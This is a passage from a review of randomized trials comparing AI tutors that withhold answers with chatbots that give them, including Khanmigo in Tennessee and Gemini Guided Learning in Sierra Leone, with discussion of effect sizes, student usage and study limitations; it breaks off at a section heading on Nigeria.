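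The exam scores are harder to explain. GPT Base could have hurt students by showing them wrong methods or by letting them copy instead of practicing. To separate these, Bastani and colleagues checked whether the GPT Base group did especially badly on exam problems whose practice versions GPT-4 tended to get wrong. Wrong methods made no clear difference, and arithmetic mistakes had only a weak association with lower scores. Taken at face value, the estimates imply the group would still have lost 3.5 of the 5.4 points if GPT-4 had always been right, but the interval around 3.5 runs from a loss of about 9 points to a gain of about 2.

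The practice scores also suggest that students copied answers. Students who read a solution should catch an arithmetic mistake more easily than a wrong method, but both kinds of error lowered practice scores by similar amounts. The researchers conclude that students used GPT Base as a "crutch" and that this caused most of the harm. That explanation is more likely, but the exam data alone can't rule out a sizable effect of wrong answers.

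None of this isolates the effect of withholding answers. For that, the trial would have needed two more groups, one with an AI that gave out the teachers' correct answers and one with an AI that withheld answers but had no answer key. If the AI without a key was wrong half the time, it might have done harm by telling students that a correct attempt was mistaken or by hinting at a method that doesn't work.

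Other researchers have since tested something close to each of these missing versions, with different people and tasks. The deficits that Liu and colleagues found came after correct direct answers. Li, Liu and Ye tested an AI that followed a general prompt to coach students.

### Changing only the prompt

*Is ChatGPT a Boon or a Bane for Learning?* (Li, Liu and Ye, 2026) reports a randomized trial with 583 students in 12 analytics courses. *The Answer Machine*, a blog review of the paper, describes the design and results. Students practiced with standard ChatGPT, a coaching version or a search engine. They then took an exam on paper, with problems that matched the practice problems in topic, difficulty and format.

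Both versions of ChatGPT used the same GPT-4 model. For the coaching version, the researchers wrote a prompt of about 200 words that told GPT-4 to help students break the problem down, give them essential background knowledge and let them reach the answer themselves. The prompt also told it not to give the final answer. Educators call this approach guided discovery. The review describes general instructions, not a set of solutions, so an answer key is unlikely to explain the results.

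Students with standard ChatGPT scored 7.1 points higher than students with a search engine during practice, but 4.2 points lower on the exam. Students who had used the coaching version scored 9.2 points above the search group on the exam and 13.4 points above the standard ChatGPT group. According to the review, the effects persisted in an assessment weeks later. The review does not give the spread of scores, so these gaps can't be converted to standard deviations and compared directly with those in Turkey.

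Standard ChatGPT lowered scores most on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions, where students who had used it scored 7.7 points below the search group. As with the fraction problems, an answer such as "C" doesn't show the method, while a full answer to an open question includes at least some of the steps.

Students also spent longer on each problem with the coaching version, about a minute and a half compared with about a minute with standard ChatGPT. Among students with the coach, each extra minute per problem was associated with an exam score 4.3 points higher. Among those with standard ChatGPT, extra time was not associated with higher scores. At the coaching group's rate, the additional half minute per problem would account for only about 2 of the 13.4 points. This estimate is uncertain because students chose how long to practice.

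How students used that time probably matters more. With the coach, they asked 57% more follow-up questions and submitted answers that were less similar to the AI's text.

This trial comes closer than the Turkish one to showing the effect of coaching alone, but it doesn't isolate the effect of withholding answers either. GPT-4 also had instructions to break problems into parts and explain the background. An AI that only withheld answers might have left students stuck.

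### A programming exercise in Munich

*The Dissociation of Performance and Learning in AI-Supported Programming Education* (2026), by Patrick Bassner and colleagues at the Technical University of Munich, found no such advantage for coaching. Students in an introductory programming course had 90 minutes to complete a Java exercise. One group had Iris, an AI tutor that gave hints but no full solutions. Another could get complete answers from ChatGPT, and a third could use only ordinary web resources. Both AI groups did better on the exercise than the web-only group, but neither showed greater understanding of the concepts.

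Contractor and Reyes compared how much each group improved on a knowledge test that students took alone. The Iris group improved by 0.07 SD less than the web group, and the ChatGPT group by 0.01 SD less. Both differences are close to zero.

This does not show that coaching and direct answers are equally good, because the trial could easily have missed an effect as large as the one in Turkey. The researchers randomized 452 students but analyzed only 275. If those 275 were divided about evenly, each group had around 90, too few to reliably detect a gap of 0.2 SD. The exclusions could also have made the groups less alike, as they did in the first fractions experiment by Liu and colleagues. And a single exercise may teach too little for the kind of help to matter.

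The ChatGPT group did no worse on the test than the Iris group, so the results do not support the university's claim that students learn less with unrestricted ChatGPT. Its summary describes a "comfort trap", in which smooth progress hides weaker engagement and less learning. The survey results give a better reason to prefer Iris. Students in both AI groups reported less frustration and mental strain than students without AI, but only Iris increased their intrinsic motivation (interest in the work for its own sake). That could lead students to practice more if it lasted over a whole course, but nobody can tell from one exercise.

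### Training students instead of restricting the AI

A school can also leave the AI unrestricted and train students to use it as a coach. This works with any chatbot and costs little, but students can ignore the advice.

*Beyond Access* (Amanlou, Amou-Jafari and colleagues, 2026) compared guided chatbot use with unrestricted use and no AI in a four-week summer course on probability and statistics at the University of Tehran. All students watched the same lectures and wrote their answers to the same practice assignments by hand. One group had no AI, and another could use a chatbot running GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, however they liked. A guided group used the same chatbot after slide-based training in asking for reasoning and step-by-step hints instead of answers, practicing actively and checking the chatbot's responses. This group also received weekly reminders.

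Everyone took the quizzes and the final exam alone. The scores are out of 100:

| Group | Fourth practice assignment | Fourth quiz, alone | Final exam, alone, two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 52 | 50 | 56 |
| Unrestricted AI | 66 | 57 | 56 |
| Guided AI | 52 | 73 | 70 |

The unrestricted group averaged highest on the fourth practice assignment, and the guided group averaged highest on the quiz that followed. On the final exam, the guided group was 14 points ahead of both other groups. This is weak evidence for a lasting gain of that size, which would be remarkable.

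The researchers placed students in groups by hand to balance their first-week scores, so the trial was not randomized. Only 37 of the 57 enrolled students took part in enough of the course to be included in the final analysis, leaving 12 or 13 in each group. The confidence interval for the guided group's lead over the unrestricted group on the final exam runs from -1 to 29 points. The lead over the no-AI group is equally uncertain. The clearest result is the guided group's 23-point lead over the no-AI group on the fourth quiz, but this was one of many comparisons.

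Another problem is that Amanlou and colleagues regrouped four students according to how they had used the chatbot. The researchers moved two students from the unrestricted group to the guided group because they had used it much as the training recommended, and moved two guided students the other way because they had not. They did this before looking at the outcome scores, but students who ask for reasoning without being told to may simply be stronger.

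Moving four students between groups this small can change the result considerably. Suppose all four were in the final analysis, and the two who joined the guided group scored 20 points higher on the exam than the two who left it. The regrouping alone would then have accounted for nearly 7 points of the 14-point gap.

Two randomized trials that Contractor and Reyes summarize also steered how students used an ordinary AI, with opposite results. Hou and colleagues had 95 undergraduates review material on construction engineering, which none of them had studied. Students who worked through a structured sequence of prompts with an AI assistant scored 0.86 SD higher on a later unaided test than students who had only the lecture slides. Students who used the same assistant without the structure scored only 0.09 SD higher than the slides group. With roughly 30 students per group, the gain from using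 the structured prompts could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.35 to 1.4 SD.

Franco and colleagues found no benefit from guidance in a larger trial of 572 students at the University of Nottingham. After a 15-minute lesson in Esperanto, students practiced for about 20 minutes and then took an exam alone, with a reward for good scores. One group could only browse the web, another had ChatGPT, and a third had ChatGPT and brief written advice on using it to learn. The advice reduced how often students pasted in the questions but did not raise their scores. Compared with the browsing group, the advised group scored 0.12 SD lower and the group with ChatGPT but no advice scored 0.04 SD higher. Neither difference was statistically significant.

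Students in both ChatGPT groups attempted fewer practice questions. In a 20-minute session, even a useful conversation with an AI takes time away from practice. The guidance may also have been too slight, since reading advice is a much weaker intervention than following a set sequence of prompts.

### What students thought they had learned

Students in Turkey did not notice that direct answers had hurt them. After each exam, Bastani and colleagues asked them how much they had learned and how well they thought they had done. The GPT Base group gave about the same answers as the control group, although it scored lower.

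Students in the GPT Tutor group misjudged their results differently. They thought they had done better on the exam than control students thought they had, although the two groups scored nearly the same. They rated the practice session more useful than control students did, but did not report learning significantly more. Their optimism is understandable because they had just scored 64.5 in practice, compared with 28.4 for students without AI.

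Students in both AI groups also valued the help. When the researchers asked students how many minutes of exam time they would give up to have the AI, the GPT Base group offered about 2 minutes more than the control group, and the GPT Tutor group offered almost 4 minutes more.

In the trial by Li, Liu and Ye, students rated the coaching version as more useful for learning than standard ChatGPT. Yet those who used standard ChatGPT reported more of the mental effort that helps people learn, according to *The Answer Machine*. Their exam scores suggest they put in less of that effort.

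In Tehran, by contrast, the guided group's average estimate of its quiz score on the last topic was within a point of the actual score. Students without AI overestimated their scores by 17 points on average, and students with unrestricted AI underestimated theirs by 14. This could mean that asking for hints shows students what they don't know, but the groups were small and partly regrouped. In the much larger Turkish trial, coaching made students more confident but no better at the exam, so students' opinions are a poor guide to whether a tutor works.

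### When coaching helps

The table compares the groups' scores on tests they took alone. A plus sign means that the group named first did better.

| Trial | Students | Unaided test | Coaching vs direct answers | Coaching vs no AI | Direct answers vs no AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bastani and colleagues | 839, randomized by class | End of each session | +0.18 SD | −0.01 SD | −0.19 SD |
| Li, Liu and Ye | 583, randomized | Exam after practice; effects persisted weeks later | +13.4 points | +9.2 points | −4.2 points |
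| Bassner and colleagues | 275, randomized | After one exercise | −0.06 SD | −0.07 SD | −0.01 SD |
| Hou and colleagues | 95, randomized | After one review task | +0.78 SD | +0.86 SD | +0.09 SD |
| Franco and colleagues | 572, randomized | After one practice session | −0.16 SD | −0.12 SD | +0.04 SD |
| Amanlou and colleagues | 37, not randomized | Two weeks after the last quiz | +14.2 points | +14.4 points | +0.1 points |

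In the last three trials, "coaching" means training or guidance for students who used an ordinary AI. "No AI" includes web search in the trials by Li, Liu and Ye, by Bassner and colleagues, and by Franco and colleagues. The differences in Munich, Nottingham and Tehran are all small or uncertain enough that they could be due to chance.

Contractor and Reyes similarly compared six experiments that steered how learners used AI, four of which are in the table. Steering raised later test scores in four of the six, by 0.13 to 0.78 SD. They count the Turkish trial as one in which both groups used the same tool, but they overlook that only GPT Tutor had the teachers' solutions.

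Coaching can beat direct answers by preventing a loss that direct answers would have caused, or by teaching people more than they would have learned without AI. In Turkey, the coach's whole advantage came from avoiding a loss. In the construction course, unguided use did no harm, so the advantage came from extra learning. Li, Liu and Ye found both effects. Of the coach's 13.4-point advantage, 4.2 points came from avoiding a loss and 9.2 were a gain over using a search engine.

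A coach protects learning only where students would otherwise copy answers and learn less as a result. The Turkish classes fit this description well. Depending on the session, 49% to 68% of students' first messages to GPT Base about a problem asked for the answer or just repeated the question. In Munich and Nottingham, students with unrestricted ChatGPT did about as well alone as students without AI, so a coach had little or no loss to prevent. Switching to a coach should therefore help students who already ask for explanations less than students who paste in their homework.

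It is harder to say when coaching beats having no AI. Only two of the randomized trials found that it did, and none of the obvious explanations fits all the results.

Coaching may look good when the alternative is poor. The construction students without AI had only lecture slides, while the Turkish control group practiced on problems that closely matched the exam. But in the trial by Li, Liu and Ye, the coached students did better than the search group, even though that group also practiced on problems that matched the exam.

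Another possibility is that students need some knowledge before they can use a hint. Li, Liu and Ye found that coaching helped students more if they were already familiar with the course. Each additional point on the familiarity scale went with a further 6.6 points on the exam. However, the construction students had never studied the subject and still gained a great deal. In Turkey, students with better previous grades did not clearly benefit more from GPT Tutor than other students.

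The coach may also have given too much help in Turkey. GPT Tutor could tell students the next step, give more information if they were still struggling and confirm whether an answer was right. A student could reach the solution through hints and guesses without being able to repeat the work alone. That would explain why students scored 64.5 in practice but no better than the control group on the exam. The trial tested only one version of the coach, so it can't show whether a stricter one would have taught students more or just left more of them stuck.

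## Do students use a tutor that withholds answers?

Most students seldom use a tutor that withholds answers, even when it is free and one click away. The trials that compared coaching with direct answers built practice sessions around the AI, but students in an ordinary lesson can ignore it. A two-year trial of Khanmigo in Tennessee found that nearly every student tried the tutor, but the typical student sent it a message in only about one in six of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake. Students with Khan Academy and Khanmigo learned slightly more mathematics than students in the usual remedial lessons, though practice without the AI could account for the gain. The trial can't show whether students gave up on Khanmigo because it wouldn't give them answers, as some news reports concluded. That may be true of some students, but many other kinds of learning software are also used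 by few students.

### A two-year trial in Tennessee

In *One Click Away*, Oreopoulos and Low (2026) tested Khanmigo in 18 middle schools in Hamilton County, Tennessee, from 2024 to 2026. The students were behind in mathematics and already attended remedial sessions in groups of about four to eight. Schools scheduled a daily session of 25 to 40 minutes, but assemblies, tests and staff absences reduced that time.

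The researchers randomly chose one or two grades in each school to spend these sessions on Khan Academy, with Khanmigo available. The other grades kept their usual lessons. Of the 53 grade groups, 28 had Khanmigo. Khan Academy matched exercises to each student's latest test scores. Khanmigo coached students without giving answers. Students could open it from a chat icon on the exercise page, next to suggested prompts they could click.

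In 14 of the 18 schools, the comparison classes used other practice software, such as Waggle or IXL, at least some of the time, but none of it had a conversational AI. No group used Khan Academy without Khanmigo, so the trial measures the effect of the two together.

Students in the Khan Academy grades gained 1.3 national percentile ranks more per term than the comparison students, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.1 to 2.4. That is like moving from the 25th percentile to just past the 26th. The effects over a school year, with intervals calculated from the standard errors, were:

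| School year | Gain over comparison students | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First year | 0.02 SD | −0.05 to 0.09 |
| Second year | 0.08 SD | 0.00 to 0.16 |
| Both years combined | 0.06 SD | −0.01 to 0.13 |
| Second year, estimate for a full year of participation | 0.14 SD | 0.01 to 0.28 |

The estimate of 0.14 SD is for a full year in the remedial program, but students left when their scores improved, and by the last term about 40% of those in the analysis had gone. Oreopoulos and Low kept them in the analysis because dropping the most improved students would make the program look less effective than it is. The average gain therefore includes many students who were no longer using Khan Academy. To get the full-year estimate, the researchers scaled up the second-year gain based on the share of the year students had spent in the program, about 61%. This assumes that students stop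 benefiting as soon as they leave. If they keep some of the benefit, 0.14 SD is too high.

Even the smaller gains are uncertain, because the per-term gain has a p-value of 0.051, just above the usual 0.05 threshold, under a method suited to a small number of groups. Oreopoulos and Low also registered the state mathematics test as a main outcome, but those results were not ready in August 2026. The state results matter because the current analysis relies on a different test, and Khan Academy uses scores from that test to choose students' exercises. Practice may therefore fit it unusually well.

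The program cost only about $15 per student per year because the schools already staffed the sessions. Intensive human tutoring produces gains of 0.2 to 0.4 SD a year but costs several thousand dollars per student.

### Practice alone could explain the gain

Students assigned to Khan Academy practiced on it for about 30 minutes a week, while comparison students hardly used it. Attendance at remedial sessions was 94% in both groups, so the program changed what students did in the sessions rather than how many they attended.

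Oreopoulos and Low compare the gain with earlier research on Khan Academy without Khanmigo. Eames and colleagues estimated that each hour of practice raised scores on the same test by 0.0047 SD on average, and by 0.0086 SD in classrooms that used the time most efficiently. The Tennessee students averaged 10.8 hours of practice in the second year. At those rates, practice alone would produce a gain of 0.05 to 0.09 SD, and the measured gain was 0.08.

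In the Khan Academy group, students who mastered more skills per week improved more on the test. Among students who had mastered similar numbers of skills, those who chatted more with Khanmigo did not improve more. This is limited evidence that Khanmigo doesn't help, because it would presumably help by getting students to master more skills, and the comparison removes that benefit.

So the gain can be explained without Khanmigo, but the tutor may still have contributed. In *Students didn't get answers from Khanmigo. They didn't want its questions, either*, an article for the education news outlet the Hechinger Report, Barshay (2026) wrote that the tutor "didn't add anything". Testing that claim would require a group that used Khan Academy without Khanmigo, and the estimates are too imprecise to rule out a modest benefit. The best reason to think Khanmigo contributed little is that students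 rarely used it.

### What students sent to Khanmigo

For the second year, Oreopoulos and Low matched messages to Khanmigo with the exercise records of 563 students in 16 schools. They divided the students' work into 100,017 exercise sessions, each lasting from the start of one exercise to the start of the next. In 56,362 of these, the student made a mistake or restarted the exercise.

Almost all students (96%) messaged Khanmigo at least once. The median student did so on 33% of practice days and in 14% of all exercise sessions. The median was only slightly higher, at 17%, for sessions with a mistake. Use varied widely. A quarter of students sent messages in about 8% or fewer of their sessions with a mistake, while a tenth did so in at least half.

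The researchers also sorted the messages by type. The examples here are their paraphrases of students' messages, except for the suggested prompt, which is Khan Academy's wording.

| Type of message | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Answer to Khanmigo's question, without explanation | 39.4% | "6 x 8" |
| Click on a suggested prompt | 24.2% | "Help me check my answer" |
| Mathematical question or step of reasoning | 14.5% | "what is perpendicular?" |
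| Minimal reply or request for the answer | 12.6% | "idk" |
| Off-task | 9.3% | "say a joke" |

Student messages that give only an answer are hard to interpret because Khanmigo asks many short questions. A student who types "6 x 8" may be following the tutor's reasoning closely or may be guessing. The share of messages that show real engagement is just over half if all of these answers count and about one in seven if none do.

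Students sent an average of 168 messages each over the school year, but only about 24 contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. Over the same period, the average student made a mistake in about 100 exercise sessions.

### Did students leave because Khanmigo withheld answers?

Barshay reported that when Khanmigo refused to give answers and offered questions or hints instead, students "largely stopped using it". Chalkbeat, an education news outlet, reported that many students sent off-topic messages or tried to get Khanmigo to give them the correct answers.

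Students' messages to the unrestricted AI in the Turkish trial showed that they wanted answers. One student in Tennessee told Khanmigo to give the answer because they saw no point in redoing a problem already marked wrong.

However, the Tennessee students still in the remedial program averaged about 2.6 conversations a week with Khanmigo in both fall 2025 and spring 2026, the second year of records. Their weekly practice rose from 42 to 48 minutes, so conversations per minute of practice fell by about an eighth. The decline would probably have been much larger if most students had tried Khanmigo, been refused an answer and left.

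Requests for answers were not especially common either. They belonged to a category that made up 12.6% of messages and also included replies such as "idk" and "yes". Requests for answers and off-task messages together made up at most 22% of the total.

Neither finding rules out Barshay's explanation. The message records cover only the second year, and some students had used Khanmigo the year before, so they may already have learned not to bother asking for answers. The average could also have stayed steady if some students quit after a refusal while others began using the tutor more. The most useful evidence would be what students did after Khanmigo refused them an answer, which Oreopoulos and Low don't report.

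Students may also make little use of these tutors because they don't know what to ask. Sal Khan, the founder of Khan Academy, said that AI tutoring doesn't necessarily fill the gaps in knowledge that keep students from asking questions (Barnum, 2026, *Why Sal Khan’s AI revolution hasn’t happened yet, according to Sal Khan*). But trouble finding the words can't be the whole explanation, because students in Tennessee could click a prompt asking for help instead of writing a question, and in most sessions with a mistake they did neither.

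Habit may matter more, since a student used to guessing again may never think to open a chat. Khan Academy inadvertently tested this on January 29, 2026, when it changed Khanmigo so that the chat opened by default soon after the page loaded. Oreopoulos and Low found no detectable change in how often students sent messages, overall or in sessions where they made a mistake, or in how many they sent once they had started. The closed window was probably not the main thing keeping students from using the chat. However, this was only a before-and-after comparison, and students still had to decide to reply.

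Shyness is harder to assess. A chatbot might make asking for help less embarrassing than raising a hand, but Oreopoulos and Low report no survey of students' reasons. Students could also get help from the adult who led their small group or from Khan Academy's instructional videos. A student who ignored Khanmigo and asked the adult would look the same in these records as one who gave up.

Giving students full solutions does not guarantee that they will use a tool. *We built the AI study tool every parent wants* (Naim, 2026) describes an Israeli mathematics app with more than 10,000 exercises, each with a complete solution in text and video. The company later added a free AI assistant that could explain any step. Only about 10% of students used the app, and most of those soon stopped. Naim runs a business that sells human tutoring and was arguing for human tutors, so the evidence is not neutral.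 The app was also meant for practice between lessons, not for a scheduled class.

Coaching doesn't always discourage students. In the Turkish trial, students valued the coach more than the AI that gave answers, though the coach was also more accurate.

The Tennessee trial had only one version of the tutor, so its data can't show whether low use came from a dislike of hints, shyness, habit or not knowing what to ask. An experiment could test the effect of withholding answers by randomly giving some students a tutor that withholds them and others the same tutor with answers on request. If the second group used it far more, withholding answers would be a major cause of low use. If both groups ignored it, something else would be the cause.

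### Sal Khan's reading and the redesign

Before the trial came out, Khan attributed low use to most students not asking for help. Barnum reports his analogy of sitting at the back of a classroom and waiting for students to ask: "Some will; most won't."

In *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*, Khan accepts that students did not use the tutor, Khanmigo, often. Khan attributes this to the barriers that keep students from seeking help, made worse by an interface that waited for them to start, and not to Khanmigo's capabilities. Oreopoulos and Low also consider engagement the main problem, but they leave open whether students would make more use of a more capable tutor, such as one that could talk or see their work. They found that opening the chat by default changed nothing, which suggests that the interface needs more than a small adjustment.

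Oreopoulos and Low calculated the 0.14 SD gain by scaling up the average for everyone assigned to the program, because looking only at students who stayed would bias the comparison. Khan considers this the most important result, but he describes it as the gain among students who stayed in the program for the entire second year. Khan makes a stronger point when he notes that most comparison classes used rival software, which makes any gain more impressive. But this is a point in favor of Khan Academy as a whole, not of Khanmigo in particular.

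By then Khan Academy had rebuilt the tutor. According to Khan Academy's *Built in the Open*, it decided to rebuild it in January 2025 and tested the new version with about 5,100 students in five districts during the 2025–26 school year. Its partner districts began getting the new version in summer 2026, after the Tennessee trial had ended.

Khanmigo is now part of the exercise instead of a separate chat. Before a student has tried a problem, it offers encouragement and gentle hints. After a wrong answer, it appears automatically and can be more direct, even walking the student through the work. This relaxes Khan Academy's original rule that the tutor should not give students the answer, since some of its help is now closer to a worked solution. Schools can turn Khanmigo off.

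Khan told Barshay about a plan to give students credit for redoing a missed problem with Khanmigo's help. The redo would count toward the correct answers they need. This would give the student who saw no point in redoing a problem a reason to do it, but it could also encourage students to rush through the conversation to get the credit.

Some evidence suggests that the tutoring itself has improved. In product tests between October 2025 and April 2026, Khan Academy found that giving Khanmigo a summary of a student's recent work made the student 3.4% more likely to solve the next problem without help. Offering a short review of earlier skills the student hadn't mastered raised that likelihood by 2.7%. But these tests measured only the next problem in the same session, after students had received tutoring. They don't show whether more students will choose to engage with Khanmigo. *Built in the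 Open* quotes enthusiastic teachers and students but does not give the share of pilot students who responded when Khanmigo appeared.

In a separate experiment in the same Tennessee district, students whose chatbot appeared without their asking for it did slightly better on an unaided quiz a week later, Chalkbeat reported.

### Low use of other tutors

Scheduled lessons probably made Khanmigo look more popular than it usually is. Khan Academy's *Learning in the Open* reports that only around 15% of all students with access engage with it. The 96% figure from Tennessee comes from students who had time set aside for Khan Academy, and a single message or click during the year counted as use.

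Stanford researchers found even lower use of an AI reading tutor. *Access is Not Enough* (Robinson, Gormley and colleagues, 2026) reports two trials, one with 174 elementary students in after-school programs and one with 181 during the school day. Some students used the tutor alone, and others had a person with them to encourage them and deal with technical problems. All students were supposed to use it for at least two 30-minute sessions a week.

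Among the students working by themselves, 61% in the after-school programs and 53% in the schools used the tutor at least once. Including those who never used it, students averaged 2.2 and 5.2 minutes a week, respectively. In a typical active week, they used it for 13 and 26 minutes, but they were active in only four or five weeks of trials that lasted 14 to 31 weeks.

Having a person present added about 1 minute of tutor use a week in the after-school programs and 4.4 minutes in the schools. It did not make students more likely to try the tutor. It also did not raise reading scores, which is unsurprising because total use remained far below the planned hour.

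The tutor's refusal to give answers probably doesn't explain the low use, because the children's main task was to read stories. In Chalkbeat's *Research on AI tutoring ran into a problem* (2026), Robinson said the researchers don't know why use was so low. Some children may have found the platform dull, and teachers may have directed them to other work. Robinson said students never used the tutor enough to show whether it works.

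Students who used the reading tutor tended to be higher achievers and were less likely to receive special education. If this pattern is common, optional AI tutors may do least for the students who most need help. It would also make users look more successful than non-users even if the tutor taught them nothing.

Low use is an old problem in educational software. Barshay (2026), in *Same researcher, opposite results*, describes a rule of thumb that only about 5% of students use a learning program as its makers recommend. Students often underuse newer AI tutors too. Jacobson (2026), in *AI Tutors Not Yet a Replacement for Humans, Research Says*, reports that 249 of 8,036 young students in Utah at risk of falling behind in reading, or about 3%, used the AI tutor Amira for the recommended time. Since students also underuse software without a chatbot, withholding answers can't be the only reason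 they stay away from AI tutors.

Use can be higher when teachers assign the work. About half of 6,000 middle school students in an Arizona district used an AI mathematics tutor called Goblins for at least two problems a week, on problems their teachers had chosen. But only 6% used it for half an hour a week, so whether this counts as high use depends on how much practice students need. Naim reports that use of the Israeli app also rose after human tutors began assigning exercises in it. More than half of the students who received assignments completed them, although this isn't directly comparable with the 10% who had used the app on their own. Use was also high in a trial in Sierra Leone.

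### Switching the coach off

Students in Tennessee could ignore Khanmigo, but they couldn't switch it to giving answers. Students using ChatGPT often can, because OpenAI lets them turn off study mode in the middle of a conversation and get the solution.

The controls for parents and schools limit this only partly. An education workspace can require study mode, but the requirement doesn't cover custom versions of ChatGPT or conversations inside projects, according to OpenAI. The study hours that parents can set for teenagers have the same exceptions and don't apply to existing conversations, so a teenager could get around them by returning to an old chat.

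### What low use means for learning and dependence

Students who ignore a coach can't learn much from it and are unlikely to become dependent on it. In Tennessee, students with Khan Academy and Khanmigo did slightly better on average on the district's test than the comparison students. But they sent only about 24 substantive messages each in a year, so the trial did not test whether heavy use of a coach creates dependence.

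Low use also limits the gains schools should expect from coaches that did well in experiments. If 15% of students use a tutor and they improve by 0.2 SD, the school average rises by 0.03 SD, too little for even a trial the size of the one in Tennessee to detect reliably. Getting twice as many students to use the tutor would raise the average more than making it better at explaining fractions.

A student who ignores a coach like Khanmigo may copy the solution from another chatbot instead of working alone, and so still get direct answers. The Tennessee records cover only messages to Khanmigo, so they can't show how often this happened. It was probably uncommon in small groups with an adult in the room. At home, students can always turn to a chatbot that gives answers, so a coach protects only those who choose to keep using it.

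## Where do coaching tutors raise learning, and where do they fail to?

Coaching tutors have raised test scores in several trials where teachers planned lessons around them or students set aside time to study with them. In Sierra Leone, students gained about a quarter of a standard deviation in mathematics after eight weeks of lessons with Gemini's Guided Learning mode. At the University of Maryland, students with access to a course tutor got lower grades than students without it, although few students used it. These trials compare a tutor with ordinary teaching or study, so they can show whether introducing a tutor helped, but rarely whether coaching was the reason. Students with a tutor usually also got something else, such as new lesson plans, extra practice or help from a person.

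### Eight weeks of lessons in Sierra Leone

*Teaching with Gemini* (2026) reports a trial of Guided Learning in 12 government-supported junior secondary schools in Port Loko District, Sierra Leone. Google's LearnLM team ran the trial with Fab AI, an organization that works on technology for the students who are learning least. The trial enrolled 1,763 students aged 13 or older in 48 classrooms in grades 7 and 8.

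Within each school and grade, the researchers randomly assigned about half the classrooms to use Guided Learning in two of their four weekly mathematics lessons. The others kept their standard lessons. Each school took part for eight weeks in late 2025. Students could not switch to ordinary Gemini because their accounts worked only in Guided Learning mode.

The researchers asked for 12 hours of use, and classrooms in Sierra Leone averaged about 15. About 69% of students reached 12 hours, far more use than Oreopoulos and Low saw with Khanmigo in Tennessee. The students in Sierra Leone did not have to decide to ask for help, because their teacher told them to open the tutor and gave them something to type.

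Oxford MeasurEd, an education research consultancy, wrote and scored the tests that students took before and after the trial. Using an outside test writer is a strength, since a company that writes its own test can end up favoring whatever its tutor teaches. Half of the questions covered material taught during the trial, and the rest covered broader or earlier mathematics. The scorers did not know which students had used Gemini.

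| Analysis | Gain from Guided Learning | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Adjusted for starting scores (headline result) | 0.258 SD | 0.027 to 0.488 |
| Not adjusted | 0.216 SD | −0.05 to 0.48 |
| Comparing how much each group improved | 0.317 SD | 0.03 to 0.60 |

By chance, the Guided Learning students started 0.17 SD behind the others. The unadjusted estimate does not correct for this, so it is probably too low. The headline estimate is the most sensible of the three, but it is compatible with anything from almost no gain to a gain of nearly half an SD.

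A gain of 0.258 SD would move a student from the 50th percentile to about the 60th. Google also describes it as 1.2 to 1.7 years of learning. *Five recent AI tutoring studies*, a review posted on the forum LessWrong, mentions an estimate that students in low- and middle-income countries improve by 0.15 to 0.21 SD in a school year, and dividing 0.258 by those numbers gives Google's range. The range is high mostly because a typical school year adds little to test scores in these countries, not because the students covered more than a year of the curriculum in eight weeks.

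The trial also produced an estimate of 0.38 SD for students who completed the full 12 hours. This is probably too high because it assumes that students with fewer hours gained nothing. Google's team also reports that students benefited by a further 0.016 SD for each hour they used the tutor. But that number comes from spreading the average effect over the hours of use, so it can't show whether the fifteenth hour helped as much as the first.

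### Stronger students gained more

Students who started with better mathematics scores gained more from Guided Learning. The estimated gain was 0.25 SD for a student with an average starting score, about 0.45 SD for one who started a standard deviation above average, and about 0.06 SD for one who started a standard deviation below. A school that bought the program for its weakest students might see little improvement.

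The whole gain also came from grade 8, where students scored about 0.35 SD higher with Guided Learning. Grade 7 students scored 0.08 SD lower. *Teaching with Gemini* reports in its appendix that the grade 7 loss is statistically significant, but the result comes from 16 classrooms, and standard methods often understate uncertainty with so few. It is safer to conclude that grade 7 showed no gain than that the tutor did harm.

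The advantage for stronger students may partly be an advantage for older ones, because both grades took the same test and grade 8 students probably started with higher scores. Both advantages fit the idea that students need some knowledge before they can use a hint, which the results of Li, Liu and Ye also suggested.

Google's team suspects that weak reading, unfamiliarity with computers and low motivation held some students back. The gain hardly varied with students' scores on an English reading test, even though Gemini teaches through text. Working in pairs may have hidden a reading problem, since a student who struggled with a message could ask a partner what it meant.

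### What the teachers and partners added

Guided Learning was one part of a structured lesson. The teacher first introduced the goal and checked what students already knew. Students then worked with Gemini in pairs, the class discussed what they had found, and the teacher summarized the main points.

One student in each pair typed while the other took notes and helped think through the questions, and they swapped roles each lesson. To agree on what to type, the students must explain their reasoning to each other, which may help them learn regardless of how the AI replies. The teacher walked around and helped pairs who could not think of a good question, a difficulty Khan blamed for some of Khanmigo's low use.

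Teachers also wrote starter prompts for students to type into Gemini. The chat records contain 113,344 messages. Gemini asked guiding questions in 76.4% of its messages and gave direct solutions in 2.1%. Another Google model classified the conversations, and those in which students mainly sought answers made up only 5.0% of the total, weighted by length. But students who start with a teacher's question have less opportunity to ask for the answer, so the 5.0% doesn't measure how often they would have sought answers on their own.

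Answer-seeking fell from 25% in the first week to 6% in the last. Ghahramani's (2026) article for Google DeepMind, *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone and beyond*, presents a similar decline as evidence that students came to want understanding as well as answers. That may be right, but students may also have learned that Guided Learning would not give them solutions, or teachers may have got better at writing prompts.

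The standard classrooms had neither Gemini nor the new lesson format. Their teachers had attended the same day of training as the Gemini teachers, which helps rule out training as the explanation. But no classrooms tried the paired lessons with a textbook or with ordinary Gemini, so the trial can't separate the effect of the coaching from the effects of pair work, class discussion or the appeal of using a tablet. Google's team acknowledges this and describes the program as a combination of teaching, peer work and AI.

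Extra time spent on mathematics may also have contributed. Four lessons a week add up to 24 hours over eight weeks, but some classrooms logged more than that with Gemini alone, so they must have either used it outside normal lessons or run for longer than planned. Teachers described students rushing to class and asking for more time with the tutor. If enthusiasm for Gemini led students to do more mathematics, that is a benefit of the program, but it is different from better teaching per hour.

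The teachers may also have learned from Gemini. In focus groups after the trial, many said they used it to prepare lessons and had found new ways to explain topics such as fractions. Because many taught both treatment and comparison classes, some of what they learned could have reached the comparison students and made the measured gain smaller.

Google made the product, helped design the trial and led the write-up. Its philanthropic arm and the Gates Foundation provided funding. Fab AI led the evaluation, a separate research firm collected the data, and the researchers registered their analysis plan in advance. These steps make it harder to produce a favorable result by choosing the test or the analysis afterwards, but they don't help separate the effect of the lesson format from the effect of the tutor.

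### An ordinary chatbot in Nigeria

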